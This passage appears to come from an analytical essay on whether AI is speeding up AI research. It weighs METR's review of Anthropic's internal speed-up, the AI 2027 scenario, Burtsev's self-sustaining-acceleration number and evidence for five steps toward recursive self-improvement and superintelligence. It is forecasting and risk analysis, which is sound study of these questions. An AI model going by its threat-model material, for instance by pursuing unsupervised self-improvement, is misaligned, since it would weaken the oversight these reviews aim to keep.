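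Linch (2026) argued in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up only the research, not the supply of chips or data. Research must therefore more than double in speed for overall progress to double. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and only the algorithmic half sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast.

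In *AI 2027*, the multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027. This fits the judgment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that METR's result is several months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario was too fast for 2025 and may have been slightly too slow for 2026. The comparison is loose, because nobody measured the scenario's multiplier directly and the even split between algorithms and computing power is an assumption.

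The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were accurate, most of the individual gain did not carry over to the company's progress. The gap could be due to waiting for experiments, extra work of little value, or overestimation. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But a bottleneck can reduce the benefit of each improvement for a long time before it stops progress.

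METR's account of how people and AI divided the research fits the early stages of *AI 2027* better than the later ones. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 had expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

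Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is now in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already passed this early-warning threshold. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought Anthropic already had.

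### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, which can double even if progress can't sustain its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes faster progress from self-sustaining acceleration with a number that must exceed 1 for gains to build on one another, like k in Fermi's pile. This number compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. In Burtsev's model, extra chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the number. The number can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices the acceleration.

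METR's result fits either case. AI's help may have made research faster once, leaving Anthropic's scores on a steeper but straight line. Or each model may be speeding up development of the next by more than its predecessor did, in which case the line will curve upwards. METR thought AI's contribution was growing, and that progress could accelerate further by default. That supports the upward curve, but one year of data, with several new models and a change of slope, can't distinguish a curve from a steeper line very well. Burtsev recommends measuring the feedback and the rising difficulty separately over several development cycles instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark.

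His model also complicates Hanson's argument that discoveries would leak from one company to another. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gets an effect of 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the two together is 1.1. Leaks would then keep one company from pulling far ahead, as Hanson expected, but they would also help the whole industry accelerate.

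### Evidence for the five steps

Step 1, the claim that people can build a capable AI programmer, now has strong support. AI agents write much of the code at leading laboratories and complete many research tasks on their own, though they still fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Getting this far took two decades after 2000, deep learning and a vast amount of computing power, whereas the original claim that year was that a small team could do it from principles it already knew or nearly knew.

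The evidence for step 2, that the programmer can improve its own design, is good if people are allowed to take part. AI helps develop its successors, and METR attributes most of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI. None of the studies here reports an AI designing a better successor without people, which would be stronger evidence.

Researchers have begun to quantify step 3, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold at which each improvement makes possible another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is that this threshold hasn't yet been reached, but using one different figure from their paper reverses that result. METR's later finding makes a strong loop more likely but doesn't measure its strength.

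Whitfill and Wu's estimates for step 4 support opposite conclusions. METR found no serious bottleneck, which gives the argument some support, but the evidence comes from a company whose supply of computing power was still growing. It doesn't show what would happen if AI's abilities grew a hundredfold while the chips stayed the same.

Step 5 still depends on extrapolation. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, which is step 3, simply continuing the trend implies superintelligence within a year. She called that extrapolation naive.
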